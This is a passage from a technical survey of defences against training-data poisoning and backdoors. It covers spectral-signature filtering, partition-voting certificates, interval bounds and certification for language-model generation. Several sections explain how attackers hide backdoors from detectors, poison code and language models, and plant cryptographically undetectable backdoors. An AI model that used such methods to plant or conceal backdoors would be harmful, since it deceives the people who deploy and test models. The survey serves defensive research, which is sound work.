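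On the Enron emails with 1% poison, Sever's error was at most 7.3% under any attack tried, while the highest errors for simpler defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The attacks were generated using Koh and colleagues' method with many different settings. In a drug-design regression task with 10% poison, Sever had a squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other defences did worse than no filtering under attacks tuned to defeat them, because they removed mainly good data and so increased the influence of the poison.

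With 3% poison, Sever's worst error on the emails rose to 13.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the model classified them correctly, and that Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering lowered the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had done the most damage. However, the team added that round after seeing which attacks worked, so the result is weaker evidence of how Sever would perform against an attacker who plans for three rounds.

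Many standard robust methods for linear regression tolerate corrupted outputs but can fail if even one example also has a corrupted input. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) show in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* that filtering the inputs first is enough to give such methods good error guarantees.

### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that filters from robust optimization, the approach behind Sever, did not reliably detect backdoor examples. One likely reason is that a network that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are small.

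One method looks for high variance in the network's internal features. If planes with a small mark are labelled "bird", the mark alone predicts that label, so training can amplify it. The marked planes can then form a separate group among the features of the bird class, even though the mark is too faint to stand out in the pixels.

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the features that a late layer computes for every image, and subtract their average.
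3. Find the direction in which these features vary most, which is the top singular vector of the table of features.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. If the class could contain up to k poisoned images, remove the 1.5k images with the highest scores.
6. Train a new network on what remains.

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. Filtering removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error on marked images was within one percentage point of the error of a network trained on clean data. The defender had to guess the number of poisoned images, and a guess of 250 means discarding 375 images from every class, most of them clean.

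Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. Suppose that within a class, the clean and poisoned features each have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction. The top direction separates the two groups almost completely if their averages are at least

s·√(6/η)

apart, where η is the poisoned share of the class. That is 11 standard deviations for 5% poison and 24 for 1%. The constant is loose, so the method can work at smaller distances. But nothing in the theorem forces a trained network to separate the groups at all, and an attacker can try to prevent it.

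### Attacks that hide the signature

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned training images that have plausible labels, no visible trigger, and features that overlap with those of clean images in the same class. In its test of the spectral method, the poisoned class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew which class this was and could remove 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

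Attacks aimed at one chosen test image can be just as hard to filter. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Witches' Brew*, an outlier filter removed 500 images, including 248 of about 2,000 poisoned ones. Random removal would be expected to catch 200.

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process program code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) notes that earlier work had detected simple triggers at high rates, and it tests several singular vectors instead of only the top one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration had a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Developers could even prefer the poisoned model to a clean one, so ordinary performance tests give little protection.

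Spectral signatures were still a common starting point for detecting poisoned data in 2025, but they offer no general guarantee against an attacker who plans for them. Zhao (2026) warns that the features the filter examines limit how well it works, and that an adaptive attacker can hide the poisoned group or attack the detector itself.

The method is even harder to apply to language-model pretraining, because it examines one class at a time and pretraining text has no class labels. The poison can also be extremely rare. If η were as small as the 0.00016% in the 2025 pretraining study, the theorem would require a separation of more than 1,900 standard deviations.

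### Influence functions

Developers who notice a suspicious prediction may want to know which training examples caused it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. For a training example z and a test example z′, the influence of z is

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′) · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. I(z, z′) is the rate at which the loss on z′ changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing z from a training set of n examples therefore changes the loss on z′ by about −I(z, z′)/n. For an ordinary average, the same calculation shows that a point's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, without limit, so one far point can ruin the mean.

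If a road-sign classifier misreads a stop sign, the developers can rank the training images by influence and inspect the highest-ranked. They might find mislabelled signs, or learn that the classifier relies on the background. But the influence formula is a linear approximation, and Zhao points out that it can fail if retraining would move the parameters far, so it doesn't certify anything.

Influence functions estimate the effect of one example at a time, whereas poisoned examples have a combined effect. If 250 near-identical images contribute to the same backdoor, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. Developers also need a suspicious prediction to start from, and a backdoor may not produce one until someone uses the trigger. Attackers can use influence functions too, and Koh and colleagues based one of their attacks on them.

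## Certificates against poisoning

Filtering limits the average damage from poisoned data, and only if the clean data meet certain conditions. A poisoning certificate guarantees that a single prediction stays the same for every training set the attacker could produce, whatever the clean data look like. Nobody can retrain on all those training sets, so researchers use two main approaches. One is to build a classifier in which each training example can influence only a small part. The other is to keep a single model and bound every version of it that training could produce.

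### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) took the first route in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), which works as follows.

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example, and use it to assign the example to one of m parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model vote on a new input, and return the class with the most votes.

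Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. After k insertions or deletions, the gap has shrunk by at most 2k, so a winner that started at least 2k + 1 votes ahead is still ahead.

The proof doesn't depend on what the poisoned examples contain or how the models learn, but it does restrict how examples are assigned to parts, and it requires training to be deterministic. If the system assigned examples by their position in a list, one insertion could push every later example into a different part. Without deterministic training, a model could change its vote even when its data stayed the same, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

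Suppose the road-sign developers split 50,000 images into 1,250 parts of 40 and train one model on each. For one test image, 700 models vote for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and 250 for other classes. Each inserted image affects one part, so it can change only one vote and narrow the 400-vote gap by at most 2. An attacker therefore cannot change the prediction with 199 insertions, but could force a tie with 200. A replacement is a deletion plus an insertion, which can affect two different parts, so the prediction is guaranteed against only 99 replacements.

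The developers count these votes using the training set they have, which may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds because it covers removing images as well as adding them. If an attacker has inserted at most 199 images, removing them all would leave the prediction unchanged.

### What voting costs

DPA was the first method to certify individual predictions against general poisoning. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. GTSRB is a dataset of German road signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

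| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so with 50 parts the GTSRB system could not certify any prediction against the road-sign poisoner, who may add 50 images. Adding parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. On MNIST, the models could learn from 20 images each. On CIFAR-10, the best result was nine changes among 50,000 images, and the vote was much less accurate than an ordinary network. The votes in the road-sign example were optimistic by comparison, since a CIFAR-10 model trained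 on 50 images is right only 23% of the time.

In these figures, the attacker can design a separate attack for each test image, so a single poisoned training set might not break all the uncertified images at once.

Splitting the training data among voting models can reduce accuracy even when the dataset is large. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. A single network had 52.5% accuracy, a vote among three models had 35.9%, and a vote among 16 had 18.3%. The 16-model vote could certify predictions against at most eight insertions. The voting models had narrower layers to save computation, but that explains little of the loss. A network as narrow as those in the four-model vote reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, while the vote reached 32.1%.

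Thanks to the narrower layers, training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds with the 16 models and 14 with the single network.

Voting also stopped some attacks that were too large for any certificate. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor triggered by a 16 × 16-pixel black square. With 32 poisoned images, it worked on 70.3% of test images against the single network and on 22.5% against the 16-part vote. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, voting cut the success rate from 67.4% to 0.35%. Each model in the vote trains on about the same percentage of poisoned images as the single network, but only a sixteenth as many, which may be too few for it to learn the backdoor. With 384 poisoned images, however, the 16 × 16 square worked over 97% of the time with or without voting.

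### Attackers who can only change labels

If the attacker can change labels but not images, each model can safely learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. Levine and Feizi also assign images to parts by their sorted order. A label flip doesn't change this order, so it affects one part instead of possibly two. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy was 50% at 392 flips.

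Randomized smoothing is another defence against label flips. In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that, in principle, flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times and takes a vote. A few flips by an attacker then barely change the distribution of training sets. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the result of the vote without training thousands of them. According to Levine and Feizi, this method tolerated 175 flips on CIFAR-10 by the same measure.

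Adding Gaussian noise to the training images has been less successful. The certificate covers changes whose total ℓ2 size, summed over the whole training set, is within the certified radius. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 attempt on 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s in which the largest certificate was equivalent to two pixels. Each voting model also had to be trained on a noisy copy of the entire dataset.

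### Getting more from the votes

Later work kept the partitions and tightened the counting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) assigns each example to several models. Suppose the method cuts the data into 800 pieces instead of 50 and sends each piece to 16 of 800 models. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data, but one poisoned image now reaches 16 models.

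If all 16 models had voted for the winner, the attacker could reduce the gap by 32 votes out of 800, the same share as two out of 50. But if ten had voted for the winner, four for the runner-up and two for other classes, the attacker could reduce the gap by two votes for each of the ten, none for the four and one for each of the other two, for a total of 22. The certificate adds up the attacker's possible gains from the k pieces where they are largest. This method raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB without lowering clean accuracy. Its drawback is that it needs more models, 16 times as many in this example.

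*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for classes that have no chance of winning. In the road-sign example, 250 models voted for neither of the top two classes. In a second round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. If the 250 split 170 to 80 in favour of "stop sign", the count becomes 870 to 380. The gap grows from 400 to 490, enough to withstand 244 insertions in that round.

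A second round also gives the attacker new options. The attacker could push the winner out of the top two in the first round, or replace the runner-up with a third class that does better in the second. The certificate has to cover whichever option needs the fewest changes.

Combined with finite aggregation, the run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.79 points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of 12 to 27 points over earlier work, but those come from a system with better-trained base models, to which the run-off added at most 3.7 points.

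### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a reason why better counting has brought only modest gains. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit that applies to every defence. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can reliably predict the right label. The conjecture is that if the training set has N examples, an attacker can defeat any learner by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times

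N/n

examples. "Defeat" means that the learner does no better on that input than guessing at random among the classes.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 examples to learn and the training set has 50,000. If an attacker poisons 50 of them, an average of one in every 1,000 is poisoned.

A more formal argument starts with two possible data sources that have different right answers. If the probability of any event differs by at most 1% between them, a learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell which source its data came from. An attacker can make data from one source indistinguishable from data from the other by changing about 1% of the training set. As the sources get closer, the learner needs more examples and the attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of them.

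Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, none of which closely resembles training a network on photographs. In the first, each input has its own class, and the learner has to match inputs to classes. In the second, the labels are unrelated, so the learner can only memorize them. In the third, the classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "stop sign".

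If the conjecture is true in general, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The developers can make each part just large enough to learn from, which gives about N/n parts and a certificate proportional to N/n. A constant factor could still matter a lot in practice, but any larger improvement would require models that learn from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested that idea by training DPA's models with stronger data augmentation. The models then needed half as much data on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, to reach the same accuracy. At similar certified accuracy, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues credit the augmentation, but the new models also made three to five times as many passes through the data, with much smaller batches, so augmentation may not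 explain the whole gain.

### Bounding every possible model

Voting certificates treat every changed example as if the attacker had replaced it completely. They give no guarantee against an attacker who alters 5,000 of the 50,000 road-sign images by up to 16/255 each, because every part of the training set can contain altered images. The second route can use the limit on each change.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT). Their method trains one model and keeps an interval for each parameter, which contains every value it could take under any permitted change to the data. Each training step updates the intervals as follows.

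1. Carry the parameter intervals forward through the network to get a range for each score on each training example.
2. Carry those ranges backwards to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. Bound the average gradient, allowing for up to k changed examples in the batch.
4. Move both ends of each parameter's interval accordingly.

After training, the method computes the range of scores that a test input could receive from any parameters within the intervals. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class.

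A poisoned example could have an enormous gradient, so if the attacker can replace examples, training has to clip every gradient entry to between −C and C. Replacing k examples in a batch of b then moves each entry of the average gradient by at most 2kC/b. With C = 1, ten replacements in a batch of 1,000 move it by at most 0.02. If each step changes a parameter by 0.1 times the average gradient, the interval of possible values for that parameter grows by up to 0.002 on each side per step, or 0.2 after 100 steps. The real bounds grow faster, because wider parameter intervals also widen the range of every later gradient.

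Two simplifications make the bounds looser still. The method assumes the worst k examples for each parameter separately, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. It also gives the attacker a new budget of k examples in every batch.

AGT therefore works best with small models, large batches and short training. One test model, which predicted household electricity use, had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and trained on batches of 10,000 examples. Making the network wider or deeper weakened the guarantees. For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues bounded only the last stage of training. For instance, they retrained the final layer of a small network, pretrained on retinal scans, to recognize a new kind of abnormality. Once 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could have wrong labels, the certified accuracy was no better than the accuracy before retraining.

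On MNIST with label flips, DPA gave stronger certificates than AGT in every test. But DPA needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while AGT computed its bounds in seconds. However, AGT's guarantee applies to only one choice of starting parameters, data order and training settings.

### Exact certification

AGT's intervals can be much wider than necessary. In a toy problem with a ten-parameter model, 128 training points and an attacker who could flip one label, the intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took about two seconds to compute. An exact method reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

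Mixed-integer programming solves optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. For instance, a variable can be 1 if the attacker changes a training example and 0 otherwise. In their 2026 work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues put the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one such problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also computes an upper bound on the damage any attack could do, and the certificate is exact once the best attack found reaches that bound.

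The models in these experiments were single linear layers trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only if the attacker flipped at most five labels. With more flips, it still produced valid bounds. Earlier methods, including AGT, gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all these experiments, because each example strongly influences a model trained on so few. For now, exact certification is mainly useful for studying attacks and checking looser methods.

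### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is another way to limit each example's influence. Here the database is the training set and each example is a record, whereas Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database. Private training methods typically clip each example's gradient and add random noise.

In the simplest form, with τ = 0, replacing one example changes the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e^γ. Replacing k examples changes it by at most e^(kγ). Suppose training produces a model that gives the right answer with probability pA, and one that gives the most likely wrong answer with probability pB. The right answer remains the most likely if

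k < ln(pA/pB)/(2γ).

With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, this allows 14 replacements when γ = 0.1 but only one when γ = 1. Lowering γ usually requires more noise, which reduces both accuracy and pA.

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, so the guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a single trained model. Estimating these probabilities would require training many models. Sosnin and colleagues describe privacy-based guarantees as statistical and suited to limited poisoning scenarios.

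### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces tokens one at a time, and each depends on those before it. If an attacker changes the third token, a certificate for the fourth that assumed the original text no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt voting to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divide the fine-tuning data among many copies of a model and let the copies vote on every token. Each copy continues from the text chosen by the vote so far. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

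Stability guarantees that the attacker can't change any token, while validity guarantees that the attacker can't force a particular harmful output. If poisoning makes some cleaning advice begin with "To" instead of "You", it violates stability but does no harm. Validity is meant to rule out outputs such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

The two guarantees can differ greatly in strength. Suppose 20 copies split 8, 7 and 5 among three harmless words. One poisoned example can change the winner, so there is no stability. But a harmful word with no votes needs at least five to win or tie, because if it took four, one of the harmless words would still have at least six. Targeted Partition Aggregation, which Ghitu and Wicker introduce, computes this minimum by taking votes from the leading words first.

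Their largest test used a model with one billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100. For the median request, an attacker would need 249 changes, about 0.5% of the data, to make the system produce a different valid tool call. The maximum possible was 250, so the copies voted almost unanimously. A replacement counts as two changes under the threat model, so the guarantee covers only about half as many replacements. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

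Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used 20 parts and models with one to four billion parameters.

| Average number of tokens certified | One change | Nine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 5.8–6.3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, with a run-off | 8.0–8.3 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Validity | 20.5–25.4 | 8.2–9.2 |

A run-off therefore keeps about eight tokens stable against a single change, but only about one token against nine changes. Validity lasts longer than stability, but in the worst case the certificate allows, the attacker could still force a harmful answer after eight or nine tokens.

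Real attacks were less effective than this worst case. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to inject a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into the models' answers. Where the attack worked best, voting cut its success rate from 40–49% to below 6%. One of the three models mostly resisted the attack even without voting. The certificates can't explain this protection, because poisoning 10% of the data is enough to reach every part. A likely reason, as in the ImageNet experiments, is that each copy is trained on fewer poisoned examples.

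The main practical problem is speed. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel could remove most of the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

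All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so the certificates don't cover poison in the pretraining data. A backdoor planted there could be present in all 500 copies and control every vote. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require splitting the pretraining data too and pretraining a separate model on each part.

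## Where protection against one threat fails against another

The certificates and test results so far each assume that the attacker stays within one permitted set. A real attacker can use any of these sets or combine several, for example by poisoning the training data and later altering the pixels of a rotated sign.

### From one norm to another

Converting a certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides its radius by √d, so for an image with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 2.3/255 to each value. The reverse conversion is worse, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 therefore covers ℓ2 changes of only up to 0.031.

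Adversarial training has no such formula, so researchers have to measure how well it protects against other threats. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, ℓ1 changes of 7.8, or rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They also trained networks against two threats at once, by running both attacks on every image and training on whichever result had the higher loss. The table shows accuracy when the attacker may use whichever of two threats works better on each image.

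| Trained against | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ or geometric attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other threat only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit set by the specialized networks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of two accuracies, each reached by a specialized network against its own threat. Joint training therefore lowers robust accuracy by about five points, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

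For some data, the conflict is unavoidable. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can make the weak features of a class +1 object look like those of class −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 cannot do this, because it takes a total change of 600. It can, however, flip the strong feature of a class −1 object from −1 to +1. After these attacks, both objects have a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features that average −0.03. No classifier can tell them apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

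On MNIST, a network trained jointly against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes looked robust under gradient attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network had learned to ignore any value below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, as with rounded colour values, so gradient attacks miss these changes.

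Later methods have made modest progress. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network against ℓ1 changes and another against ℓ∞ changes, then find a curve of parameter settings between the two that also resist attacks. They combine layers from several networks on this curve and train a router to choose among them for each input. Under the worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, this method was more accurate than its strongest rival by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100. The router is a new target, because an attacker can try to steer an input to layers that are weak against the attack. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude networks with poor worst-case robustness.

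Results against several norms depend heavily on the radii. *S2O* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for two sets of limits, one of which allows ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, ℓ2 changes of 0.5 and ℓ1 changes of 12. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, and these limits effectively test a defence against two threats rather than three.

### Pixel changes combined with rotations

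The table also shows that defences against pixel changes give little protection against geometric attacks, and vice versa. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy against pixel changes. An undefended network had 5.9% accuracy under the geometric attack, and ℓ∞ training raised this only slightly.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove a conflict between protection against shifts and protection against pixel changes. Suppose the features form a grid and the attacker can shift the strong feature to any of 49 positions, hiding it among weak ones. A classifier can ignore all 49 positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which the pixel attacker controls. As the number of positions grows, the lowest possible average error over the two attacks approaches 50%.

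Results for other image changes are more mixed. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, started with an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and briefly trained copies of it against different attacks, including blur, fog and elastic distortion. Training against norm-bounded changes improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training against most of the others reduced robustness to norm-bounded changes. The starting point may explain part of this asymmetry, since the network already had ℓ∞ robustness that further training could reduce.

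Protection against each threat separately doesn't guarantee protection against both together. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. This cut the accuracy of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of a similar MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. An attacker allowed the full amount of both changes would do at least as much damage.

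Splitting the budget between two norms is much less effective. Suppose the full ℓ∞ budget lowers a linear classifier's score by a and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by b. An attack that uses a share β of the first and 1 − β of the second lowers the score by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. Neural networks behaved similarly, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

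A certificate can cover a rotation followed by a pixel change if the certified region extends beyond the rotated images. In the earlier TSS example, the image at each certified angle had a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and the image at any angle in between was within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 from one of those images. Any further pixel change with an ℓ2 size below 0.2 therefore stays inside a certified ball. DeepG's linear bounds enclose only the rotated images, so they would have to be widened to cover extra pixel changes.

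Defences against norm-bounded perturbations and geometric attacks don't cover every change to a photograph. Li and colleagues found that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Such changes are too large for the usual norm balls and don't move any part of the image.

### When the answer should change

A classifier can also be too stable. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of drawing a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, which turns it into a 7. Ten fully white pixels are enough for such a line, a change with an ℓ1 size of 10, which is the budget Tramèr and Boneh used on MNIST. A classifier with a certificate of that size at the original 1 must also label the new image a 1, so the certificate guarantees a mistake.

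Researchers call a model excessively invariant when its prediction stays the same even though a change to the image has changed its true class. If the nearest image of another true class lies at distance r, a model with a certified radius larger than r must misclassify at least one of the two images. This distance varies from image to image, but a benchmark applies one radius to all of them. A 2024 scaling study found that some CIFAR-10 photographs no longer fit their labels after a perturbation of 8/255.

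In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked certified digit classifiers by making small changes to the images. People gave the changed images a new label, but the classifiers provably kept the old one. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers more vulnerable to this attack.

Robust accuracy can't reveal excessive invariance, because it counts the original label as correct for every image in the permitted set, including any whose true class has changed. To find excessive invariance, researchers need people to label the changed images, or a permitted set that excludes changes of class.

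### Certificates for poisoned models

A verifier analyses the finished network, so poisoned training data can't make its certificate false. But the certificate may cover the answer the poisoner wanted. If poisoning has caused an airport scanner to classify a particular dangerous bag as safe, a certificate for that bag proves only that small changes to the image won't correct the error.

A backdoor's trigger may also lie outside the certified radius. A 6 × 6 pixel sticker covers 108 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 size of 5.2, about ten times a radius of 0.5. If a trigger fits inside the radius, a certificate for the clean image proves that adding the trigger won't change the prediction. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* notes that certificates therefore stop backdoors that act like small perturbations, but not those triggered by physical objects or by the meaning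 of a scene.

Poisoning can also target the certificates. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that adds correctly labelled, slightly altered images to the training data. The attack reduced the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30%, and the same images worked against other training methods and network designs. The remaining certificates were still valid, but they covered smaller changes to the input. Published certified accuracies therefore depend on clean training data, although the proof behind each certificate holds even when the data is poisoned.

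*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies backdoors that make certification fail when the trigger is present. If a system passes uncertified inputs to a human operator, an attacker can overload the operator without obtaining a false certificate. Removing the least active 75% of one MNIST network's neurons, a standard defence against backdoors, restored certified robustness on triggered images to only 38.0%.

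### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training can protect against one kind of poisoning. Suppose a poisoner moves each training image x to some x′ within ε and leaves the labels alone. The original x then lies in the norm ball of radius ε around x′, so

L(f(x), y) ≤ max L(f(x′ + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A network with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images must therefore have a low loss on the original ones. Lue Tao and colleagues developed this argument in 2021. It doesn't cover changed labels or inserted images, and in practice it relies on an attack that nearly finds the maximum loss.

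Whether adversarial training protects against poisoning depends on the form of the poison. In 2020 Cheng-Hsin Weng and colleagues found that making networks more robust to adversarial examples also made them more vulnerable to backdoors. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on features that survive small changes, such as a bright sticker that always appears with the same label.

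### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing the finished model can't always reveal a backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved this in 2022 using digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

1. The attacker adds a check to an ordinary classifier. It tests whether the faintest details of the input contain a valid signature of the rest.
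2. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.
3. The attacker can plant a signature in any input with a small change. Anyone else who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

This proof covers testers who can only query the model, since someone who reads its code might notice the check. For some simple networks with randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from testers who can see every parameter and the training data. Their proof that this backdoor stays hidden relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption.

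In these constructions, the attacker controls the training procedure, as a company hired to train the model would. The constructions don't show that someone who can only insert training images could plant such a backdoor. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to remove even undetectable backdoors without finding them, if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial rule.

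The result for fully visible networks also limits verifiers. A sound verifier can't certify a backdoored network at a radius that includes the trigger. If an efficient, sound verifier regularly certified the clean version, its output could be used to tell the two networks apart, which the proof rules out. Such a verifier must therefore almost always return "unknown" for these networks, even when there is no backdoor.

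### Joint certificates

A certificate fully covers backdoors only if it holds for every combination of permitted training set and permitted test input. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) builds such a certificate from the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data. It runs an ordinary verifier on each model at the test input and counts a model's vote as firm only if the verifier certifies its prediction.

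Let N1 be the number of firm votes for the winner, N2 the number for the runner-up and N3 the number of models without a certificate. In the worst case, the trigger turns all N3 uncertified models to the runner-up. Each inserted or deleted training example can then corrupt one more model and narrow the gap by two. The prediction holds against k such changes if

N1 − N2 − N3 > 2k.

In the road-sign example, 700 of 1,250 models voted for "stop sign" and 300 for "speed limit", so the prediction could withstand 199 insertions. Suppose the verifier certifies 600 of the stop-sign votes, 250 of the speed-limit votes and 200 of the other 250. The remaining 200 models are uncertified and could all vote for "speed limit", which reduces the gap to 600 − 250 − 200 = 150. If the attacker may also change the test image, the prediction therefore withstands only 74 insertions.

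Zhang and colleagues tested this on a malware detector. They poisoned 0.1% of its training data, and the trigger changed up to three of the 2,351 features that describe each program. The table shows results for malware with the trigger, followed by accuracy on clean test files. CROWN-IBP trains and certifies a single network against changes to the test input.

| Defence | Passed as harmless | Detected | No certified answer | Clean accuracy |
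|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 62.04% |
| Partition vote (DPA) | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |

The partition vote guarantees that its certified answers are the same as they would be if its models had been trained on clean data. But the trigger can fool even models trained on clean data, because it changes features that matter for detecting malware. PECAN's guarantee covers both the poison and the trigger, so its certified errors should be mistakes that the system would also make without an attack.

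PECAN achieves this mostly by declining to answer. It also declined to classify 56.42% of clean files, which would be impractical for most uses. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, 25.47% of the malware got through.

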